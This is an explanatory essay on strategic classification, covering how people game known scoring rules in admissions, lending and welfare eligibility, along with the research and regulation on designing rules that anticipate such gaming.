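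Scarcity creates one problem that robustness to adversarial examples does not cover. If a college has 100 places and ranks its applicants, each candidate's chances depend on what all the others do. Paying for test preparation may be useless if everybody else pays too, and an honest candidate can lose her place even if her own application stays the same. A test that alters each application separately and checks the decision will not detect these effects.

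The other concerns rules that make honesty worthwhile. Economists rely on the revelation principle, which holds that if people can misreport freely, any outcome that a rule produces when they lie can also come from a rule that gives them no reason to lie. Vorobeychik cites a 2021 proof by Zhang and Conitzer that this can fail when there is a limit to how much people can misreport. Suppose loan applicants can inflate a credit score by up to 10 points, and a bank accepts anyone who reports at least 660. Applicants with a true score of 650 inflate it and get in, but those with 640 cannot reach the threshold. If the bank lowered the threshold to 650 so that the first group could report honestly, applicants with 640 would inflate their scores and get in too, so no rule can produce the original result while leaving applicants no reason to lie.

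An owner can also make dishonesty unprofitable without making it impossible. Vorobeychik and two colleagues studied a decision-maker that can audit only some applicants and penalises those it catches lying. Standard adversarial tests cannot account for such a penalty, because they assume the attacker will always attack if a permitted change would succeed.

### When the worst case is the wrong guide

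A system's owner can ignore an opponent's motives and guard against the worst case, which is at least as bad as anything a strategic opponent would choose. This works in a zero-sum game, because whatever is best for the opponent is also worst for the owner. In other games it can be wasteful or useless.

In the refund game, the worst that customers can do to the shop is overstate every claim, regardless of the consequences for themselves. A shop that checks 51% of claims would then lose an average of 24.70 dollars per claim, while one that checks every claim would lose 10 dollars. A shop guarding against the worst case would therefore check everything. But customers who care about money claim honestly under the 51% rule, which then costs the shop only 5.10 dollars per claim. The shop would nearly double its costs by preparing for customers who are willing to lose money to harm it.

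Bargaining is a more extreme case. Suppose again that two players divide 100 units and each has a private cost of 30. An agent that refuses every offer always gets a surplus of 0. An agent that holds out for an equal split also gets 0 in the worst case, because a spiteful counterparty could walk away. A worst-case test therefore gives the useless agent and the competent one the same score, and no other agent could score higher. A counterparty who wants a profit would accept the equal split, leaving the competent agent with a surplus of 20. This is a good reason to test bargaining agents against opponents who seek profit rather than opponents who seek only to do damage.

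The worst case is still useful as a limit. In the bargaining game, a rule against accepting less than 30 units prevents losses even when nothing is known about the counterparty. The worst-case assumption is also realistic for opponents who want to cause harm, such as a competitor who would pay to disrupt the shop's refunds.

### What official texts cover

Official guidance deals mainly with attacks and only partly covers gaming. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by whether they disrupt a system's service, corrupt its output, expose private information, enter through a supplier or, for generative AI, bypass restrictions on misuse. Its index includes adversarial examples (listed as "evasion"), poisoning and prompt injection, but has no entry for gaming a score, bluffing in a negotiation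 or exploiting a predictable policy.

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation broadly enough to cover some strategic behavior. It is a deliberate interference that makes a predictive system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the attacker wants. A borrower who takes out extra credit cards to raise her score arguably does that. However, the deployment-time attacks they list under this heading work by modifying an input so that the model misclassifies it. The borrower's data is accurate, and the shopper who waits for Friday has not interfered with anything.

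Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or decide university admissions, but probably not a crockery shop's refund classifier. The requirement is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so an owner's financial losses matter only indirectly.

Two paragraphs of Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act might apply to strategic opponents (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies", in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*,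 read paragraph 4 as dealing with unintentional causes and paragraph 5 with deliberate ones, and they match paragraph 5 to what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness.

On that reading, a loan applicant who games her score may fall between paragraphs 4 and 5. She acts deliberately, so paragraph 4 doesn't apply, and she is entitled to use the system, so she may not be an unauthorised third party. A lawyer could answer that nobody authorised her to alter its outputs. Paragraph 5 also lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which fits a forged payslip well but is a poor description of extra credit cards that she really holds. Paragraph 4 separately requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. That requirement could cover some effects of gaming on retrained models.

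None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 amendment moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems follow in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems that satisfy certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on conventional computer security, will automatically count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A company selling credit-scoring software may then be able to meet those requirements without testing how applicants respond to its scores.

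## Gaming a known scoring rule

A school that wants promising pupils might look at how many books applicants' parents own, since studies have linked that number closely to success at school. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters use this example in *Strategic Classification*, which introduced the problem under that name. They ask how accurate a published rule can be once applicants have changed their features, the facts about them that the rule takes into account, to suit it.

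### The rule and the response

The decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which gives each set of features a label of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The applicant's payoff is the label minus the cost:

$$f(x')-c(x,x')$$

The decision-maker's payoff is the share of applicants that the rule labels correctly:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\big]$$

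Here 𝒟 is the distribution of applicants, Δ(x) is the features an applicant presents after best responding, and h(x) is the correct label. The label depends on the original features because buying more books does not make a child more promising.

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to an applicant, so one whom the rule would reject makes the least costly change that leads to acceptance, provided it costs less than 2. An applicant whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. The decision-maker has to know these costs to predict what people will do. Podimata notes that most later work also assumes this knowledge, although the decision-maker never sees the applicants' original features.

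### Raising the threshold

Suppose a college gives each applicant a score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants whose original score is at least 0.6 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and raising a score costs 5 per unit, for example through coaching that teaches only test tricks. Nobody will pay more than 1, so an applicant will raise their score by at most 0.2.

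If the college accepts everyone who presents a score of 0.6 or more, applicants with an original score of 0.4 or more will get in, and 20% of all applicants will be admitted wrongly. If it raises the threshold to 0.8, only applicants who started at 0.6 or above can reach it, so the college makes no errors. But qualified applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 now have to pay for coaching to get in.

| Threshold | Unqualified people admitted (share of all applicants) | Qualified people who must climb (share of all applicants) | Average cost to each of them |
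|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% | – |
| 0.7 | 10% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 0.50 |

Total spending on coaching is the same in all three cases, because a fifth of applicants always raise their scores, at an average cost of 0.50. A higher threshold shifts that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

The right threshold depends on how much it costs applicants to raise their scores, and raising the threshold works only if that cost is high enough. If coaching becomes cheaper and a unit of score costs 4, applicants can raise their scores by 0.25, and a threshold of 0.8 wrongly admits 5% of applicants. If a unit costs only 2, they can raise their scores by 0.5. Even a college that demands a perfect score will then admit everyone who would score at least 0.5 without coaching, including unqualified applicants who make up 10% of the pool.

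### How hard the best rule is to find

Real applicants have many features, but some kinds of cost make the problem almost as easy as the college example. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it has this form:

$$c(x,x')=\max\{0,\;c_2(x')-c_1(x)\}$$

A cost is separable if it is the difference between two parts, one that depends only on where the applicant ends up and one that depends only on where they start. Buying books fits this pattern, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. With separable costs, the decision-maker can do as well as possible by setting a threshold on c₂, the expense of reaching a given set of features. The algorithm takes past applicants with known labels and, for each threshold that might matter, works out who could afford to reach it and counts the resulting errors. It then keeps the threshold with the fewest errors,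 which would be about 0.8 in the college example.

With data on enough past applicants, this rule can get as close as desired to the best accuracy any rule can achieve once people respond. It does so quickly even when the correct labels follow a pattern too complicated for a computer to learn efficiently. Gaming makes the fine details of that pattern irrelevant, because the rule can't separate two people who can reach the same threshold at the same cost. The best achievable accuracy may still be poor, as when books cost almost nothing.

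For general costs, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly for every large population unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This is true even if the decision-maker knows every correct label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. In the proof by Hardt and colleagues, every change of features costs either 1.5, which is worth it for acceptance, or 2.5, which is not, so each applicant would switch only to certain other sets of features. The decision-maker has to choose which sets to accept so that qualified people can reach one and unqualified people cannot. These choices can encode a standard logic puzzle, so a quick way of making them would also solve the puzzle quickly. The result covers only approximations whose error shrinks as the population grows, so a quick method might still find cruder ones.

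The difficulty is computing time, which is separate from the amount of data required. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a type of rule can be learned from ordinary data, it can also be learned when applicants game it, provided that each applicant has a limited number of possible changes. If that number is k, the learner needs roughly log k times as many examples. Without any limit, gaming can make even very simple types of rule impossible to learn.

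Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They defined the cost of changing a review as the business a spammer would lose by doing so. For example, a spammer can easily write a longer message but loses money by removing a phone number. The algorithm was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had misjudged the costs. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' responses and describe their own cost figures as rather arbitrary.

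### Who pays for a higher threshold

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured what a rule costs the people it ought to accept. They define its social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay for acceptance, whether or not they would choose to pay it:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big]$$

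The condition y = 1 restricts the average to qualified people. In the college example, they make up 40% of applicants. The burden is 0 at a threshold of 0.6, about 0.06 at 0.7 and 0.25 at 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden at 0.8, so a college that cares about its applicants might stop at 0.7.

Milli and colleagues prove that any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the ordinary best rule also imposes a higher burden. Their proof assumes that looking more likely to be qualified takes more effort or money, that looking less likely takes none, and that none of these changes affects whether someone really is qualified. In many cases, they recommend a compromise between accuracy and burden. After a natural disaster, for instance, people who need aid may find it very hard to change their features, but false claims use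 up money meant for them.

The burden is also uneven when some people find it harder to raise their scores. Suppose half of the college's applicants face a cost of 10 per unit, perhaps because they live far from any coaching centre, so they can raise their scores by only 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 then rejects those in this group who started between 0.6 and 0.7. They are all qualified, and they make up 5% of all applicants. The college could lower the threshold to 0.7 and admit every qualified person, but it would also admit unqualified applicants from the other group who started between 0.5 and 0.6, also 5% of all applicants. Every threshold between 0.7 and 0.8 gives the same total error of 5%, so the college can't decide by accuracy alone whether to turn away qualified people with high costs or admit unqualified people with low ones.

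At a threshold of 0.8, the burden on qualified people is 0.25 in the low-cost group and 0.50 in the high-cost group. Milli and colleagues prove that when two groups have the same features but one faces proportionally higher costs, raising the threshold never narrows the gap in burden between them.

A gap can also arise when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore burdens creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white borrowers. The researchers calculated this effect by assuming that each extra point is equally hard to gain, and did not observe borrowers gaming their scores.

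Strategic robustness leaves out these costs unless they eventually affect the system's owner. A college with a threshold of 0.8 and equal costs for all applicants would look perfectly robust until qualified applicants began choosing a college that did not require coaching.

### When the response makes people better

All of these results assume that people who raise their scores don't become more qualified. Suppose instead that the college's applicants raise their scores by learning the material, at the same cost of 5 per unit. A threshold of 0.6 now makes no errors, because people who start at 0.4 and reach 0.6 by studying are qualified. The rule, the costs and the presented scores are the same as before, but the 20% of applicants whom the college would have admitted wrongly are now qualified.

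To tell these cases apart, the college has to know what causes what. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or people who are already better engineers may contribute more. Past data could show the same link between contributing and skill in both cases, but only in the first would the company's rule lead applicants to become more skilled.

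Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule f encourages as the change in people's average true quality, Y, when they respond to it:

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\text{ after people respond to }f\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y\big]$$

Under this definition, a rule encourages improvement if this number is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Because the number is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if some applicants respond by gaming.

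Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses features that do not cause quality, because its effect also depends on how much effort each response takes. Suppose the company looks only at portfolios, which reflect an engineer's skill but do not create it. If applicants find it easier to practise and build a better portfolio than to polish the one they have, many will practise, and their skill will rise.

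Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which, because a general method for the first task would provide a method for the second. A company can't avoid the causal question by collecting more records of the same kind, and its intuition may be wrong. For instance, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it sounds like a good way to do so.

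#### Rewarding study instead of cheating

A decision-maker that knows what each kind of effort achieves can sometimes reward the right kind without observing the effort itself. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who sees only test and homework marks. A student with a fixed amount of time can study, cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online.

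Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour spent looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework mark only. If the grade depends entirely on one mark, the student gains most by cheating on that one. If the two count equally, an hour of study raises the grade by 2 points and an hour of either kind of cheating raises it by only 1.5, so the student studies. Studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

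The method fails if cheating is too productive. Suppose an hour of either kind of cheating adds 5 points instead of 3. A student who replaces an hour of study with half an hour of each kind then gains 2.5 points on each mark instead of 2, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can make study the better choice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such swaps are the only obstacle. If a student can't get better marks by swapping the desired effort for something else, a simple weighted sum of the marks will encourage that effort. If every weighted sum fails, so will any more complicated scheme in which higher marks never lower the grade. The proof assumes that students know the scheme and respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule or the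 effects of their own effort.

#### Using only features that matter

Another approach is to ignore every feature that does not cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. Income may directly affect repayment. Education may predict repayment only because both depend on a person's social background. If so, an extra diploma would raise an applicant's predicted chance of repaying without making them more likely to repay.

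Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based only on causal features can avoid all errors after people respond to it. For that to happen, uncertainty about who will repay must be confined to a limited range, and applicants must be willing to do enough to get beyond it. Suppose income runs from 0 to 1, everyone with at least 0.7 repays, and nobody below 0.6 does. Between 0.6 and 0.7, repayment depends on things the bank can't see, such as family expenses. The bank sets its threshold at 0.7. If applicants can raise their income by up to 0.2, those who start between 0.5 and 0.7 will reach 0.7 and repay. Those below 0.5 won't change their income, and the bank correctly rejects them. If applicants could raise their income by only 0.05, the bank would reject everyone between 0.6 and 0.65, including some who would have repaid.

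A rule of this kind also works if the bank underestimates how much people will improve to meet it. In the coaching example, the college admitted unqualified applicants when people could raise their scores more than expected. Here, greater improvement only means that more people earn enough to repay.

Outside these conditions, ignoring features such as education involves a trade-off. These features contain information about people who have not changed them, so a bank that ignores them may make more errors when few applicants respond to the scoring rule. Góis and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. A real bank would first have to establish which features are causal.

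Milli and colleagues and Góis and colleagues reach different conclusions about the effect on applicants because they study different situations. A more accurate rule always places a higher burden on applicants when nothing they do can make them better qualified, but a demanding rule may leave them better off when they can improve. Someone who games her way into a loan she can't repay will suffer when she defaults, whereas someone who raises her income gets the loan and avoids default. Most real scores, including credit scores, probably reward both gaming and real improvement.

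### How one person's gaming affects others

So far, each applicant's expense, effort and risk have not depended on what other applicants do. Hossain, Micha and colleagues point out in *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (2024) that if all parents start buying books, the price will go up. Gaming can also make other people's applications riskier or more difficult. A university may not notice a few students who falsely claim to be top of their class, but it may start auditing applications if many do. A bank that finds many inflated credit scores may make its checks stricter for everyone, including honest borrowers.

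These effects can make a well-chosen threshold wrong. Suppose coaching in the college example starts at 5 per unit of score, and the price rises by 0.5 for every 1% of applicants who buy it. With a threshold of 0.8, the price settles at 10, where applicants can raise their scores by only 0.1 and 10% of them do. The college expected qualified applicants, who start at 0.6 or above, to reach the threshold. But those between 0.6 and 0.7 now find coaching too expensive, so the college wrongly rejects them, and they make up 10% of all applicants. A threshold of 0.7 would have produced no errors.

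The decision-maker therefore has to predict an equilibrium among the applicants. Hossain and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, and that a computer can find it efficiently, if the costs and side effects meet certain conditions. One condition is that any two applicants affect each other equally. That may be reasonable for applicants of similar means, but a wealthy family that buys up coaching places probably harms a poor family more than the poor family harms it. The work is theoretical and assumes that the decision-maker knows how large these side effects are.

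### Colombia's poverty score

One of the largest documented cases of people exploiting a known scoring rule involved a points formula with no machine learning. Colombia began using it in the 1990s to decide which families should get state aid. Local governments interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education, income and family members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

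*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) describes how the abuse developed. At first, some local politicians had interviews held around election time. After the central government released the formula to local officials, a sharp drop in the number of families appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold.

In the 2010 version of their paper, Camacho and Conover report on records for about 18 million people in urban areas. Officials received the formula some time after July 1997, and the drop at 47 appeared in 1998. To check whether the 1999 recession might have pushed families below the line, Camacho and Conover applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 that did not determine anyone's benefits. They found no drop at 47 in any of them.

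Much of the evidence suggests that officials, rather than applicants, did the cheating. One municipality's records show interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same recorded answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to other people's, and 97% of them scored below the threshold. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that whoever cheated usually falsified the answers and let the program calculate the score. Some families may have cheated as well. There were stories of people hiding their possessions and borrowing children for the interview.

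Falsifying answers is manipulation more than gaming, and it does not fit the usual model of an applicant who spends money or effort to change their own features. The families who became eligible often paid nothing. The local politicians stood to gain votes and mainly risked getting caught. The drop was larger in places with closer mayoral elections, and there was some evidence that it was smaller in places with more newspaper readers and community organisations. A stricter threshold would have done little to stop officials who could enter any answers they liked. If the government had lowered it from 47 to 40, these officials could have entered answers that scored below 40, while honest families scoring between 40 and 47 would have lost their insurance.

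Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of roughly 40 million. That was about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation. They add that the money was not necessarily wasted, since the formula may have missed real need in some of the families whose scores were changed. When the government began a second round of interviews in 2003, it used a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret.

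## Secrecy, retraining and rules that anticipate gaming

After local officials exploited its first poverty formula, Colombia's government kept the second one secret. Many companies also hide their scoring rules and retrain them on recent data when they become less accurate. Another approach is to measure how people would respond to a rule and allow for that response when designing it.

### What secrecy buys

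Secrecy works as long as people can't guess what a rule rewards. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid people in Kenya to use their phones like a high earner or some other type of person. When participants did not know the payment formula, 61% of the average changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, but when they could see it, 75% went in the right direction.

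A secret rule can leak, and people can learn about it from its decisions. German volunteers pooled their credit records to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a man who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Secrecy may also conflict with the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

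### When hiding a rule backfires

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a firm that designs a rule for applicants who know it, but then keeps it secret. Applicants see how the firm treated some other people, perhaps their friends, and form their own estimate of the rule. If f is the real rule and f̂ is the estimate, the firm's "price of opacity" is

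$$\Pr\big[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\big]-\Pr\big[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_f(x))\big]$$

As before, h(x) is the correct label and Δ is the features applicants present after responding. The left-hand term is the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate of the rule, and the right-hand term is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, secrecy makes the firm less accurate.

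A small misjudgement by applicants can cause a large error. In the coaching example, a published threshold of 0.8 let the college admit exactly the qualified applicants, because those who started between 0.6 and 0.8 bought enough coaching to reach it. Suppose the college hides the threshold and applicants think it is 0.78. Those who start between 0.6 and 0.78 stop at 0.78, and those between 0.78 and 0.8 buy no coaching because they think they already pass. The college rejects both groups, which make up 20% of applicants and half of the qualified ones, although the real and imagined thresholds give different results for only 2% of applicants. If applicants thought the threshold was 0.82, the college would wrongly reject only the 2% who started between 0.6 and 0.62.

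Ghalme and colleagues prove that when hiding a rule changes someone's result, it always changes it from acceptance to rejection. Secrecy therefore helps a firm when accepting those people would have been a mistake. If the college had used a threshold of 0.6 and applicants had guessed 0.58, secrecy would have cut its errors from 20% to zero. A firm that has already raised its threshold to allow for gaming has more to lose from secrecy, because it relies on qualified people knowing how much to raise their scores.

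The researchers also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform. When applicants were fully informed, the strategic rule was about as accurate as an ordinary rule on data that nobody had gamed. Secrecy lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the firm rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule. People with few contacts on the platform would do worst. One borrower would have qualified without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details and was refused too.

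Hiding a rule can still lead to more mistakes when decisions are repeated. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. It proves that secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes.

### Vague rules and random ones

A decision-maker can also reveal part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) proposes publishing a range of possible rules and privately choosing one. Suppose again that half of the college's applicants pay 5 per unit of score and half pay 10, so that no published threshold can bring its errors below 5%. The college announces only that the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.8, and secretly uses 0.6. If applicants prepare for the highest possible threshold, unqualified ones can't afford enough coaching to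 reach it, so they buy none. Qualified ones get in with or without coaching, so the college makes no errors. But the plan fails if an applicant at 0.55 gambles on a threshold of 0.6, or if people work out the threshold from who gets in.

Randomness can discourage gaming even when everyone knows the odds. When coaching cost only 2 per unit, the best threshold was a perfect score, and the college still wrongly admitted 10% of all applicants. Suppose it instead admits a random 80% of those with perfect scores. An 80% chance of admission is worth 0.8, which buys 0.4 units of coaching, so only people who start at 0.6 or above will try, and all of them are qualified. The college wrongly turns away a fifth of them, so its error falls from 10% to 8% of all applicants.

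Once applications are in, the college would be tempted to abandon this lottery, because it knows that everyone with a perfect score is qualified and would do better to admit them all. If applicants expect that, those who start between 0.5 and 0.6 will buy coaching again. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove that this problem is common when a random rule uses a single feature and beats the best fixed rule. They suggest using noisy features, for example by limiting what the decision-maker can learn about each applicant, because the decision-maker can't undo that randomness afterwards. They also point out that some jurisdictions require college admissions to follow a fixed rule.

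When a decision-maker chooses its rule at random, the timing of the draw matters. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study people who arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary chooses. The decision-maker can guarantee an average error close to that of the best fixed rule if it draws a rule and shows it to each person before they respond, but not if people respond to the probabilities before the draw. The draw keeps the adversary from knowing which rule the next person will face, and showing the result makes that person's response predictable.

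Randomised rules may also work better when information about them leaks. In experiments in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), applicants pooled their results to learn about the rules. Randomised rules remained more accurate than fixed ones that applicants knew exactly, because applicants couldn't tell which rule they would face.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

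A company that expects people to learn its rule can keep retraining on their latest behaviour, but each new rule changes that behaviour again. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data that the model will meet. They distinguish a stable model, θ_S, from the best one, θ*:

$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\big[L(\theta,z)\big],\qquad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[L(\theta,z)\big]$$

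Here z is one person's data and 𝒟(θ) is the distribution of data when model θ is in use. A model is stable if retraining on the data that results from its use gives the same model. Finding the best model requires comparing each candidate on the data that would result from using that candidate.

Suppose a lender sets credit limits by multiplying an activity score by a weight, β. The ideal limit varies between customers with a variance of 1, and without gaming, the score would predict it perfectly. Customers inflate their scores more when β is larger, so each adds β times their skill at gaming. Skill has a standard deviation of s and is unrelated to the ideal limit. The lender can subtract the average inflation, so only differences in skill cause errors.

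The lender starts with honest data and a weight of 1. After customers respond, the variance of their scores is 1 + s²β², and only 1 of that reflects real differences. An ordinary regression on the new data therefore gives

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+s^2\beta_{\text{old}}^2}$$

The lender's average squared error, once customers have responded to the weight in use, is

$$(1-\beta)^2+s^2\beta^4$$

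The left-hand term is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the right-hand term is the error from gaming. Ignoring the score altogether gives an error of 1.

| | Skill varies little (s = 1) | Skill varies a lot (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the first five rounds | 1, 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 | 1, 0.10, 0.92, 0.12, 0.89 |
| Long run | settles at 0.68 | alternates between 0.87 and 0.13 |
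| Error in the long run | 0.32 | 5.24, then 0.76 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Error at the best weight | 0.29 | 0.56 |

When s is 3, a high weight causes so much gaming that the next regression nearly ignores the score. Customers then have little reason to game, so the new data is almost free of gaming and the following regression gives the score a high weight again. In this example, retraining settles if s is no more than 2 and cycles if it is larger. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining settles if the data changes only mildly with the model and the loss is suitably curved.

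A stable weight can still be too high. With s at 1, a lender who keeps retraining settles at 0.68, because each regression treats the inflation in the latest data as fixed. A weight of 0.59 would be better, and it would also reduce the inflation. But if the lender switched to 0.59 and then retrained, the regression would give 0.74. To keep the better rule, the lender has to commit to 0.59 and ignore what looks like an improvement.

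Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, draw the same distinction between a stable policy and the best policy with commitment. They suggest that a search engine or a government may be able to commit, while a competitive market, such as lending based on credit scores, settles on the stable policy. A lender that gave a score less weight than the data seemed to justify might lose customers to a rival that did not.

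Retraining can also hide the problem from the people doing it, because a retrained rule can fit its training data well and still fail in use. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, using numbers chosen to show how harmful gaming can be. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. After retraining, the error was 1.90 on the new training data and 1,491 in use. After 1,000 rounds, the rules were still alternating between large errors and even larger ones. A rule that anticipated gaming had an error of 6.86.

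Training on all past data, instead of only the latest round, avoids most of this damage. In the paper's online appendix, dated August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues report that the same simulation then settles at an error of 7.19, only slightly worse than the rule that anticipated gaming. But the first retrained rule had an error of 1,491, so a company using this method would have to withstand some large errors first.

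### Putting a price on gaming in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a company could avoid those mistakes by measuring gaming costs in advance. They modelled their experiment on digital lenders, which use an applicant's phone activity to decide how much to lend. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, more than the roughly 1,200 planned in their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants according to an app's predictions about them. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery charging and location.

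For the first 19 weeks, the researchers collected data on ordinary phone use and measured gaming costs. Each week, a participant received either a flat payment or an offer tied to one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The amount was also random, and some offers penalised a behaviour instead of rewarding it.

The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a typical person ½cd², so each further action costs more than the last. If each action earns β cents, the person does best by adding β/c actions, so the researchers could work out c from how strongly people responded. The last column below applies this formula to some of their estimates.

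| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Patterns such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day were harder to change than simple counts. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

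The researchers used these costs to build "strategy-robust" rules. They chose the rules that would make the smallest errors after people had responded, as with the lender's best weight. For comparison, they also built rules with LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum and drops weak predictors. Each rule used at most three behaviours, so that participants could understand it on a small screen.

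The standard rule for income, for instance, added 0.63 cents for each call a person made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text they sent and added 0.07 cents for each text they received. The strategy-robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call and subtracted 0.11 cents for each sent text. It ignored received texts and subtracted 0.12 cents for each evening text, because evening texts were somewhat harder to game.

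### What disclosure cost

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if it classified them as a certain type, such as high earners or intelligent people. The researchers randomly assigned the type, the kind of rule and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could also got a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour.

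The table shows the typical error across all the types. The error is the difference in dollars between what a person received and what they would have received if the app had known the truth about them.

| | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the strategy-robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. Both estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The 9.3% figure is calculated from the errors in the paper's August 2026 appendix. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put it at about 8%.

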